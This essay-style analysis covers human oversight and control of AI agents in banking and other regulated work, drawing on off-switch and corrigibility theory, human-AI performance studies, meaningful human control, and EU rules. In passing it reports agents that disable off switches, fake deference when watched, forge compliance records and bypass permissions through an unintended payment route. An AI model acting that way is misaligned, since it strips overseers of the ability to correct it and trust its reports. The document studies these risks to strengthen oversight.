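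Overconfidence has a similar effect to certainty. Suppose the agent believes the probability of innocence is 0.99 when it is really 0.8, and the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time. The agent calculates that review would reduce the value from 9.6 to about 8.9, so it acts alone. Review would really have raised the value from 2 to 6.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not recommend making agents as uncertain as possible, because an agent with too little confidence is of little use. They find that this loss of usefulness grows when the agent has more actions to choose from, which makes it harder to build an agent that is both versatile and open to supervision.

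### What the game assumes

The model assumes that the agent shares the person's interests, that review takes no time or effort, that there is only one decision to make, and that the person's response is the agent's only source of information about what she wants. The alert example also assumes that somebody can measure an alert closure that helps a launderer on the same scale as an hour of saved work. The law provides no such scale, so the figures only illustrate the structure of the problem.

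Removing these assumptions mostly weakens the case for deference. A perfect reviewer is worth at most 6 per alert in the example, so a bank that pays more than that for each review would do better to let the agent act. *The Oversight Game* (2025) is about when to apply limited human oversight. With the example's payoffs, perfect review is worth 7.5 when the chance of innocence is 75%, but only 0.3 when it is 99%. The bank should therefore send its reviewers the uncertain alerts, provided it can trust the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty.

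In most real cases, the person also lacks information that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version its code is for. If the code doesn't match her system, code for the older version does little harm, but code for the newer version may crash her computer. The best joint plan is for the assistant to run the older code without asking and to ask only about the newer code. This gives an average payoff of 1.75, compared with 1 if the assistant always asks. The assistant should therefore sometimes act without asking her, even though they share the same interests and she is perfectly rational.

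Garber and colleagues prove that telling the person more, the obvious remedy, can make the agent defer less under the best plan. The bank's agent will usually have read much more of a customer's file than the reviewer has, so these results fit its situation better than the original game does.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might also disable its off switch, learn what the person wants from another source, and only then decide what to do. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an agent might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences by deferring to them.

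### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is an agent's willingness to accept correction, including changes to its goals and shutdown. The off-switch game is an attempt to derive it from the agent's uncertainty. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) describes the wider problem of designing an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not try to influence whether the button is pressed, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence the button, even when they must give something up to do so.

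These results concern ideal agents that maximise expected value, and current agents may not behave that way. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a reply by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks training could plausibly make corrigibility stable by rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. Developers can try this without solving the theoretical problem. But training may instead teach an agent to look deferential when it expects someone to check, and the bank would have to establish which kind of agent it had bought.

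The bank can also rely less on the agent's willingness. The harness can withhold permission to close an alert until a person approves. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that corrigibility is most paradoxical for a superintelligent agent, which would have to accept constraints it could overcome. A bank's agent with narrow permissions is a much easier case. But permissions stop only the actions somebody thought to restrict. The agent in the research-grant test could not forge a signature, so it used a payment route meant for something else.

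An agent should not accept correction from just anyone. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* contrasts a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, with a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. A bank manager who tells an agent to stop referring a favoured client's alerts is, in a sense, correcting it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) warns that if people can change an agent's goal to repair it, they can also change it to serve private interests. Designers therefore have to decide who may change the agent, through which channels and in what ways. A bank also needs to supervise the people who can correct the agent.

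### When people make a good system worse

The requirement that a reviewer be good enough is a serious obstacle in practice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The paper reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations.

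On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a bank's reviewer would.

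Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. In the off-switch game, this corresponds to a human who can tell which of the AI's actions to allow and which to stop.

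Most of these experiments used systems that predate today's generative AI. Results were already changing within the sample, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) then looked only at generative AI, using an almost entirely different set of 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35).

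The second of these newer figures deserves some caution. It comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, since few experiments measured the AI alone. AI agents also did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, two very different collections of studies support the same conclusion, and better AI has not removed the problem.

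Part of the problem may be that reviewers rarely find out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the original result and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. When people saw the AI's explanations without that feedback, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people had both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.3), though the estimate is uncertain enough to include no benefit. None of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between them could explain the result. If feedback is what matters, its absence is a problem for the bank, which seldom learns the truth about an alert after closing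 it.

However, a reviewer can make decisions less accurate overall and still raise their expected value. If the agent whose closures are right 80% of the time has a reviewer who wrongly blocks a quarter of the good closures but catches 90% of the bad ones, the share of correct decisions falls from 80% to 78%. The expected value still rises from 2 to 5.4 because the reviewer prevents most of the harmful mistakes. An experiment that measured only accuracy would show a loss. Most regulated work similarly involves many small benefits and a few grave harms.

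The experiments also tested help with individual decisions, whereas governance includes the power to notice that an agent has the wrong aim and to replace it. They are therefore weak evidence against human authority in general, though they are good evidence that giving a person the last word does not always make a system safer. In an exploratory finding that is consistent with the arithmetic, *AutoAnalysis* reported better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This suggests that a bank should not ask a reviewer to redo decisions that the agent makes better.

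### Automated checks and liability

Software could check agents where people are too slow or make mistakes, because automated checks can cover every alert, apply the same standard at any hour, and cost very little to repeat. However, *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) argues that rules written in advance cannot govern agents that make thousands of decisions faster than any committee can follow. It adds that a system could follow every rule and pass every audit while still doing something indefensible. In the vaccine-delivery test, forged rest records passed the compliance software's checks.

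Speed is also an argument against human review, and supporters of automation can fairly say that only software can keep up. But the same arithmetic applies to an automated checker as to a human reviewer. If a second AI model accepts the same festival story, it will approve the bad closures along with the good ones, and the value will stay at 2. People are useful here because they can ask whether the check still measures what matters under the law, and change it if not. Automated checks are a strong argument against making a person approve every action, but a much weaker argument for people giving up authority over the agent and its checks.

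Another proposal is to let the bank run the agent as it likes and make it pay for any harm. The bank knows its operations better than a regulator, and if a wrongful closure costs it 30, it has a strong reason to find the cheapest effective precaution. This works best when victims know that they have been harmed and by whom. Suppose only one wrongful closure in ten is ever discovered. The bank then expects to pay 3 per wrongful closure instead of 30, so letting the agent act alone is worth 7.4 to it. A perfect reviewer now adds only 0.6 for the bank, although the total benefit to everyone is still 6.

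A court or legislature could multiply the penalty by ten to compensate for undetected cases, but it would need to know how many there are, and a very large penalty may exceed what the firm can pay. Payment after the fact also cannot repair some harms, especially in medicine. Liability is still valuable because a firm that expects to pay has a motive to supervise its agent properly. But the firm can do so only if it has kept the power to change what the agent does.

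### The case against building fully autonomous agents

One response to agents that people cannot govern is not to build them, and Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) take this position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They describe five levels of autonomy, from a model whose output has no effect on what a program does next to a fully autonomous agent that writes and runs its own code beyond predefined constraints. People give up some control at each step up. The paper compares possible benefits and risks for values such as privacy, safety and accuracy, and finds no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms.

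The strongest argument for human governance is that people could lose the ability to correct an agent. An agent that can write and run any code might disable the limits, logs and switches that people would use to catch it departing from its intended behavior. People might then be unable to regain control, so it would be unwise to wait for proof that the agent was dangerous. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows that agents able to run code can get past boundaries that their developers expected to hold.

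Mitchell and colleagues also recall a night in 1980 when American warning computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews went to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. The example supports human control, but those people had an independent source to check. Someone who had only the faulty display could not have told a real attack from a false alarm.

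The evidence for the general claim that risk rises with autonomy is thinner. The paper uses statements about agents from research, product descriptions and news reports to reason carefully about how each value would fare at higher levels of autonomy, but it does not measure the risk. It also acknowledges that some values, such as efficiency and assistance to users, can gain from autonomy as well as lose.

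Mitchell and colleagues also report the opposing case. Some proponents think that complete agents would help us understand human intelligence, or that powerful AI could offset human error and irrationality. Others expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to be fully autonomous by nature, and hope it would help with problems such as climate change and hunger. The experiments in which people made a better system worse give some support to the point about human error. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly warns that too much deference to humans could lead to catastrophic errors. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence. This seems right as far as it goes, since an institution can let an agent make many decisions unaided and still keep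 the power to restrict or stop it.

The definition of full autonomy causes more problems. An agent that writes and runs code inside a sealed test environment still has predefined constraints, so whether it counts as fully autonomous depends on how well the environment is sealed. The alert-closing agent writes no code, so it belongs one level below the top, where people decide which tools exist and the system decides which to use, when and how. A ban on fully autonomous agents would still allow it to close 900 alerts a day, even if nobody at the bank could tell which closures were wrong.

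## What makes human control meaningful

The manager of the alert-closing agent can switch it off, but she cannot tell which of its closures are wrong. Most people would say this is not enough control. Diplomats, campaigners and philosophers worried about weapons had already tried to define what such control lacks.

### From weapons to other machines

In 2012 the US Department of Defense issued a directive on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It required designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes this as arguably the first official reference to human control. The phrase "meaningful human control" appeared in 2013, in a report on British weapons by Article 36, a campaigning organisation. According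 to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the phrase was central to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons by 2014 but still has no universally accepted definition.

The vagueness of the term "meaningful human control" probably helped it spread, because people with different objections to autonomous weapons could all support it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes three of these objections. Some critics doubted that robots could tell civilians from soldiers. Others thought it wrong in principle for a machine to decide who dies. Still others feared a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be blamed for a war crime.

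American officials avoided the word "control" because it may suggest that a weapon needs constant human input. They also pointed out that an operator who approves every strike by reflex controls the weapon but exercises little or no judgement.

The phrase has since been applied to civilian technology. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, list work that applies it to automated cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and social media moderation. Firlej and Taeihagh describe US federal guidance on automated vehicles that no longer assumes a human driver. They distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which is the trust people can place in how it performs. A bank that tests its agent thoroughly and then lets it run unsupervised has only indirect control.

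### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, offered the most influential definition of meaningful human control. They start by observing that a person can be present, and even affect part of a process, without affecting the part that matters morally. A person can also have real power over a machine but badly misjudge what it can do.

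Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their solution from the philosophy of moral responsibility. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a person in the street who needs help, agree that he ought to go out, and be unable to. His behaviour does not respond to the reason, so we don't blame him as we would someone who stayed in out of laziness. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the way people decide and act, and apply the same two conditions to people and machine together.

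The first condition is tracking. A system tracks a human reason if its behaviour would have been different had the reason been different. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you see Federer about to win the Wimbledon final, switch off the television and conclude that he is champion. He does win, but you were watching last year's final, which the broadcaster was showing because rain had stopped play. Your belief is true, but you would have held it even if he had lost, so it is not knowledge.

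Machines can also be right by luck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. An agent that closes every alert with a news story behind it has the same fault.

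The bank can apply this counterfactual test to old files. It could take the restaurant's alert, move the street festival to another month and change nothing else. The agent should now refer the alert. The bank should also test whether the agent responds to a change in people's reasons. Suppose the head of compliance decides that a news story is no longer enough to clear a cash business, and the bank adds this to the agent's instructions. If the agent keeps closing such alerts at the old rate, it is not tracking her reason, however good its closures have been. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but not the humidity. The test should therefore include changes that should not affect the agent's decision, such as a different customer name.

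The person whose reasons a system tracks need not be nearby or even be its user, and may instead be a designer or a legislator. People can also improve tracking by changing the conditions the system works in, without changing the system itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists, and a bank could similarly keep cash businesses out of its agent's queue.

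The second condition is tracing. A drunk driver who causes a crash may be in no state to control the car, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. For machines, the condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects.

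Understanding a system and accepting responsibility for it can easily be split between two people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe the same split between car makers, who shift responsibility to drivers through terms and conditions, and drivers who think the car is better than it is. A bank that buys a model is in the driver's position, because its manager has to answer to the regulator for a model whose weaknesses are known to the supplier.

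The remedy begins before the agent is deployed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that pilots and other operators have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make this check unduly difficult. It seems to follow that a bank can fail the tracing condition as soon as it signs a contract with a supplier that won't disclose enough for anyone at the bank to understand what the agent does badly.

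### Immediate reasons and broader ones

Tracking requires an agent to respond to reasons but doesn't specify which ones. John Michon's older model from traffic psychology divides driving into planning the trip, choosing manoeuvres and operating the vehicle. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio worry that, under this model, a person might count as in control merely because the car follows her general plan, even if it does so through processes she neither understands nor controls.

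They instead place reasons on a scale by how close each is to an action. Proximal reasons are immediate and narrow, such as the intention to brake now. Distal reasons are broader and further from the action, such as the plan to arrive safely, or the values and rules behind that plan. Their example, retold in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), is a self-driving car that slows, merges and gives way to pedestrians correctly but fails to track the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. For instance, it might choose a fast mountain road in icy weather, even if it then handles each bend well.

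Agents are especially prone to this failure because they take many small steps. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. It has a good reason for declining each meeting, such as a slot already taken. Over a week, however, most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice, and the head considers supervising students one of her main duties. No single refusal would have alerted her, because the fault lies in the agent's whole sequence of actions, or trajectory.

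At the bank, twelve restaurants might all attribute their extra cash to the same festival. The agent could check each story carefully and close all twelve alerts, but an investigator who remembered the alerts' purpose might ask why twelve businesses with one owner had all done so well. The vaccine-delivery agents that forged rest records are a clearer case, since they responded to the immediate demand for punctual trucks but not to the reason drivers must rest. Baum and colleagues propose that people set out such broader reasons before the agent starts work, an approach they call anticipatory oversight.

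### Good reasons, and whose they are

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp has objected that "reasons" is ambiguous. As Baum and colleagues explain, a motivating reason is whatever a person takes herself to be acting on, while a normative reason counts in favour of an action whether or not anyone acts on it. If a bank manager wants a favoured client left alone, that wish motivates him but does not justify anything. Veluwenkamp argues that a system under meaningful control must track normative reasons, so an agent that only follows its user's motivating reasons is not under meaningful control.

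In one of their original examples, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. They hold that the weapon is under meaningful control because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. On Veluwenkamp's reading, it is hard to see how the weapon could count as under meaningful control, although the commander is just as guilty.

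His reading suits regulated work better, since no supervisor would accept that an agent is properly controlled because it faithfully serves a corrupt manager. But it also requires somebody to decide which reasons are good. The law settles much of this for a bank, but it does not specify exactly how many innocent customers the bank may inconvenience to catch one launderer.

Veluwenkamp also raises a difficulty for his own view. Some moral theories, including many forms of consequentialism, hold that good reasons are the same for everyone. If money laundering pays for violence, then on these theories the bank's manager, the supplier, the regulator and a passer-by all have the same reason to stop it. An agent that tracked this reason would not be tracking any particular person's reason, so we could not use tracking to identify who is responsible for what the agent does.

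Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come from people's roles. A supervisor has duties to her students that a stranger lacks, even if education has the same value for both. They accept that their theory therefore applies only where somebody has such a role. This limit matters little in banking or medicine, where the law creates the roles and often requires a named person to fill them. But the reliance on roles suggests that the role, rather than tracking, identifies the responsible person, and much of that identification has to come through tracing.

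### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the person instead of the system. They use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. In their view, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power.** She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option".
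- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. She need not know everything.
- **Self-control.** She can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, with proper regard for the other interests at stake. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software may have every other qualification and use it to do harm.

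Sterz and colleagues think the first three conditions are together enough for moral responsibility, so they sum up their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". On this view, blaming someone and protecting the public are separate aims, because an investigator whose bonus depends on clearing alerts may be fully responsible for a bad closure and still be a poor safeguard against it.

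The conditions are also useful for designing jobs. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies them to overseers' screens and tasks. It acknowledges that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, but says more satisfying work should make good intentions more likely.

Both accounts draw on the same philosophical tradition, and both hold that meaningful control requires more than a person's presence. Tracking and tracing apply to the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules, while the four conditions apply to one person. The arrangement may therefore pass even if a particular overseer is useless. It may also fail even if an overseer is excellent at her task. For example, an investigator could correctly judge every closure she sees but never see the pattern across the twelve restaurants.

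### Four hard cases

Suppose a bank clerk must confirm 400 of the agent's decisions to close alerts in an eight-hour day. He has 72 seconds for each and signs them all. He has causal power, because an alert stays open if he refuses to sign. What he lacks depends on why he signs everything. If nobody could understand a file in 72 seconds, he lacks knowledge, and the bank should give him fewer files. If the work has dulled his attention, he lacks self-control, and the bank should redesign the job. If he doesn't care enough to review the files, the bank should replace him.

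The clerk would have signed a bad closure just as readily, so his signature does not track whether the closure is right. The bank may still pass the test of tracking and tracing if the agent itself responds to the right reasons and the head of compliance understands the agent. In that case the control is real, but the clerk contributes nothing to it, and the bank should not offer his signatures to an inspector as evidence of it.

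An experienced investigator can see which closures are wrong, but the bank lets her only comment on them, not refuse them. If somebody with authority reads her comments and acts on them, she has some causal power. Sterz and colleagues think something similar may be enough for software that only recommends which students to admit. If nobody reads her comments, she has only a pseudo-option, because commenting changes nothing.

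It is harder to judge whether a right to refuse is meaningful when using it has drawbacks for the overseer. Sterz and colleagues count an unattractive option as a real one, but they also warn that people who must file a report after each override may avoid overriding when they expect their explanation to look weak. This gives the Financial Stability Board a practical reason to ask about overseers' incentives as well as their ability and authority.

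This expert also exposes a weakness in the tracing condition. She appears to satisfy its wording because she understands the agent and knows that others may blame her, and the bank has a convenient person to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven clearly don't intend this, since they say that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explicitly require a person's responsibility to be in proportion to her ability and authority to control the system.

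Taking away people's power to choose may also change how they see their own role. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, which ended in a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. An expert who can never refuse may eventually stop looking for reasons to refuse, although the experiment did not test this.

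Two seconds can be enough for a supervisor with a stop button to exercise meaningful control when the danger is visible and there is one obvious thing to do about it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a factory robot about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. They count this as a real decision, though they acknowledge that others might call it a mere jolt.

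A bank supervisor with two seconds to stop a payment may have a button that works, but she can't find out in time who the payee is and why the customer is paying, which she needs to know to decide. Meaningful control depends on having enough time to notice a problem, understand it, decide and act. An agent can make the same two seconds more useful by helping her notice the problem sooner or by showing the evidence more clearly. If she still fails, tracing the failure draws attention to whoever decided that two seconds was enough.

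An alert-closing agent that nobody can now stop, instruct or alter has no effective overseer, even if it has never made a serious mistake, because nobody has causal power over it. Whether it meets the tracking condition is less clear, because that depends on which reasons count. If the relevant reasons are those of the bank's staff, the agent fails, because it would carry on in the same way if the law changed and they wanted something else. But if tracking means responding to good reasons, an agent with excellent moral judgement might pass without any human influence. Its designers might even satisfy the tracing condition, provided they understood the agent and accepted the blame for whatever it did.

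Calling this human control would be odd. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons, which at least rules out an agent that people merely hope will respond. The four conditions are the safer test for a regulated firm, because somebody must be able to correct the agent if it starts to go wrong. An agent of this kind might well be safer than a badly supervised one, but it would stay safe only as long as its own judgement remained sound.

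### Degrees of control and how to measure them

In practice, nearly everyone treats meaningful control as a matter of degree, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions, which suggests that control is either meaningful or not. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the two conditions to judge how far a system is under control. Sterz and colleagues call an overseer effective if she is effective enough for her setting. They do not say how much is enough, but an overseer of medical equipment presumably needs to meet a higher standard than an overseer of a shopping assistant.

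A high score on one condition cannot make up for a very low score on another. Suppose an overseer notices a share n of the agent's harmful actions, has the power and time to stop a share p of those, and actually acts on a share w of the ones she could stop. She prevents

n × p × w

of them. If each share is 90%, she prevents about 73%. If p falls to 20%, she prevents only 16%, and perfect knowledge would raise that to just 18%. A bank in this position would waste its money on better explanations of the agent's decisions, because the overseer mainly lacks time or authority. The calculation leaves out the good actions that she wrongly blocks, which the bank would have to count separately.

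Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues try to make the philosophical conditions measurable by proposing four properties of a system under meaningful control. First, people should define the morally sensitive situations in which the system may operate. Second, the people and the AI should have compatible representations of each other and of the task. Third, a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority. Fourth, each of the AI's actions should be explicitly linked to a person who knows they are responsible.

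George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, based a driving experiment on the last three of these. They had 24 drivers use a simulated car that could steer itself. In one mode, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel throughout. In the other, the automation steered until the driver turned the wheel firmly enough to take over. In every automated run, the car failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, and only the driver could prevent a crash. After each run, the drivers rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". The researchers compared the ratings with measures such as reaction time and steering force.

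Researchers had predicted 15 links between drivers' actions and feelings, and the data confirmed one. Drivers felt that the car understood them better when their steering conflicted less with the automation's. But the car did not understand them, since it followed a fixed path and could not adapt to the driver.

Contrary to the prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure felt more in control. The mode with continuous shared steering produced both quicker reactions and a stronger feeling of control, which makes complacency a less likely explanation. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction may require a bigger correction, which could give the driver a stronger sense of having done something.

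The drivers were all between 23 and 36 and came from one university community, and George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence about their method. Most of the researchers' failed predictions may reflect a small sample or crude measures. The study also measured only whether drivers felt in control, and a system can track someone's reasons without that person feeling anything. Even so, the study gives a bank good reason to distrust a survey in which its reviewers say they feel in charge. The bank would learn more by inserting closures it knows are wrong into their work and counting how many they catch.

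Tracking, tracing and the four conditions give a regulated firm several things to check for any agent:

1. The agent's behaviour changes when a relevant fact or a good human reason changes, and stays the same when only irrelevant things change.
2. This holds for the agent's whole trajectory and the broader purpose of the work, as well as for single actions.
3. At least one identifiable person understands what the agent can do and where it fails, and knows that he or she will have to answer for it.
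4. The people who oversee the agent can change the outcome, and their decisions take effect.
5. They have enough information and time to tell when they should intervene.
6. They can stay attentive, and they want to prevent harm even when intervening is inconvenient for them or the firm.

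## What regulators ask of human oversight

Regulators have turned some of these ideas into requirements, though courts can enforce only some of them and the rest are advice. The main European laws date from before agents were common.

| Requirement | Whom it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers of high-risk AI systems | Binding, but only from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
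| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use those systems | The same |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make automated decisions about people | Binding since May 2018 |
| Financial Stability Board's sound practices | Financial firms worldwide | Voluntary; final text of October 2026 |
| Financial Conduct Authority's examples of good and poor practice | Financial firms in the UK | Illustrative, but they rest on binding rules |
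| Utah's prescription pilot | One company | Conditions of a temporary exemption |

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it defines largely by their use. The listed uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and setting prices for life and health insurance. The Act has no separate rules for agents, but its definition of an AI system covers "varying levels of autonomy". An agent used for one of the listed purposes is therefore high-risk.

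The alert-closing agent probably isn't on the list, which covers credit scoring, makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, and does not mention a bank's own checks for money laundering. Europe's most detailed rule on human oversight would therefore not apply to an agent that closes 900 alerts a day. It would apply if the same bank had a lending agent that took applications from the public, requested and checked documents, and then made or refused the loan.

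Article 14 requires the developer of such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The design must enable the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong
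- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

All five make good sense for a credit-scoring model, which turns an application into a number and takes no further action, but they are harder to apply to the lending agent.

An overseer's understanding of the agent in March may be out of date by April if somebody has connected a new source of data. The agent may also take thirty steps on one application before reaching a decision, choosing which documents to request and which discrepancies to pursue. An overseer could interpret the final reason correctly and still miss the earlier choice that determined the outcome.

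An overseer can easily reverse a score if nobody has acted on it, but an agent may already have sent the refusal, and the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a worse rate. Stopping the agent can be difficult too, because a safe state may not exist at every moment. If the overseer halts the agent after it has paid out a mortgage but before it has registered the bank's claim on the house, the bank has lent the money without security.

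Knowing about automation bias is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because someone can be fully aware of the tendency and still give in to it late in the working day.

### What the bank itself must do

Article 26 covers the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system (here, the bank). The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also follow the developer's instructions, keep the logs under its control and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the developer.

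The developer therefore makes oversight possible, and the bank supplies the reviewer. Neither article sets a minimum share of bad decisions that the reviewer has to catch. A bank could train her and give her a working override, yet learn very little about whether she notices bad decisions.

This division of work suits a finished product. With an agent, the bank controls much of the harness and may keep changing it. Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the developer's duties. Whether a modification is substantial depends partly on whether the developer's original assessment foresaw it. A bank that connects a new tool could become responsible for all of Article 14, perhaps without realising it. If the agent found the tool itself, it is harder to say who modified the system.

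None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, such as lending, and a year later for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, a European bank can run a lending agent without any duty under Article 14, though other laws still apply.

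### Decisions by a machine alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

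Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, a bank cannot avoid the article by having a clerk approve every refusal if the clerk's role is only a token one. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. The clerk who has 72 seconds for each file would probably not meet these requirements.

The article depends on somebody being able to point to "the decision". In a 2023 case before the EU's Court of Justice, SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts, argued that lenders made the decisions and it only supplied a number. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender draws strongly on it. This ruling should help with agents because it focuses on the step that mattered in practice, wherever it came in the process.

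It may not help enough. Suppose the lending agent asks applicants with irregular incomes for a fourth document, then a fifth, and many of them give up without the bank having refused anyone. A lawyer could argue that the repeated requests amount to a decision, but applicants who abandon a form seldom learn that others were asked for fewer documents, so few would bring the case.

Article 22 also protects only the person the decision concerns. When the agent wrongly closes a money-laundering alert, that person is the launderer, who has no reason to contest the decision. The victims of the underlying crime have no right under this article to ask for a human reviewer.

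### The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

Financial regulators have written more directly about agents. In a June draft, the Financial Stability Board offers twelve "sound practices" for financial institutions of every kind to choose from. The Board says they are not an international standard and do not replace local law, and smaller firms and lower-risk uses may need only some of them. Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption*, a law-firm analysis of the draft, still predicts that they will influence what supervisors look for.

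Sound Practice 10 deals with human oversight. The Board defines oversight as meaningful, rather than box-ticking, when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Ability and authority match what the AI Act requires of a bank's overseers. Incentive is a valuable addition because it covers cases such as an investigator whose bonus depends on clearing alerts.

American banking regulators issued guidance in 2011 on the risks of relying on models, and it shaped bank practice until they revised it in 2026. They called for "effective challenge" by informed people, which they said depended on those people's incentives, competence and influence. But the 2011 guidance defined a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. An expert can take a week to examine an estimate of how many borrowers will default, whereas an agent that closes an alert has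 already acted, and a reviewer needs to challenge the steps it took as well as the action itself.

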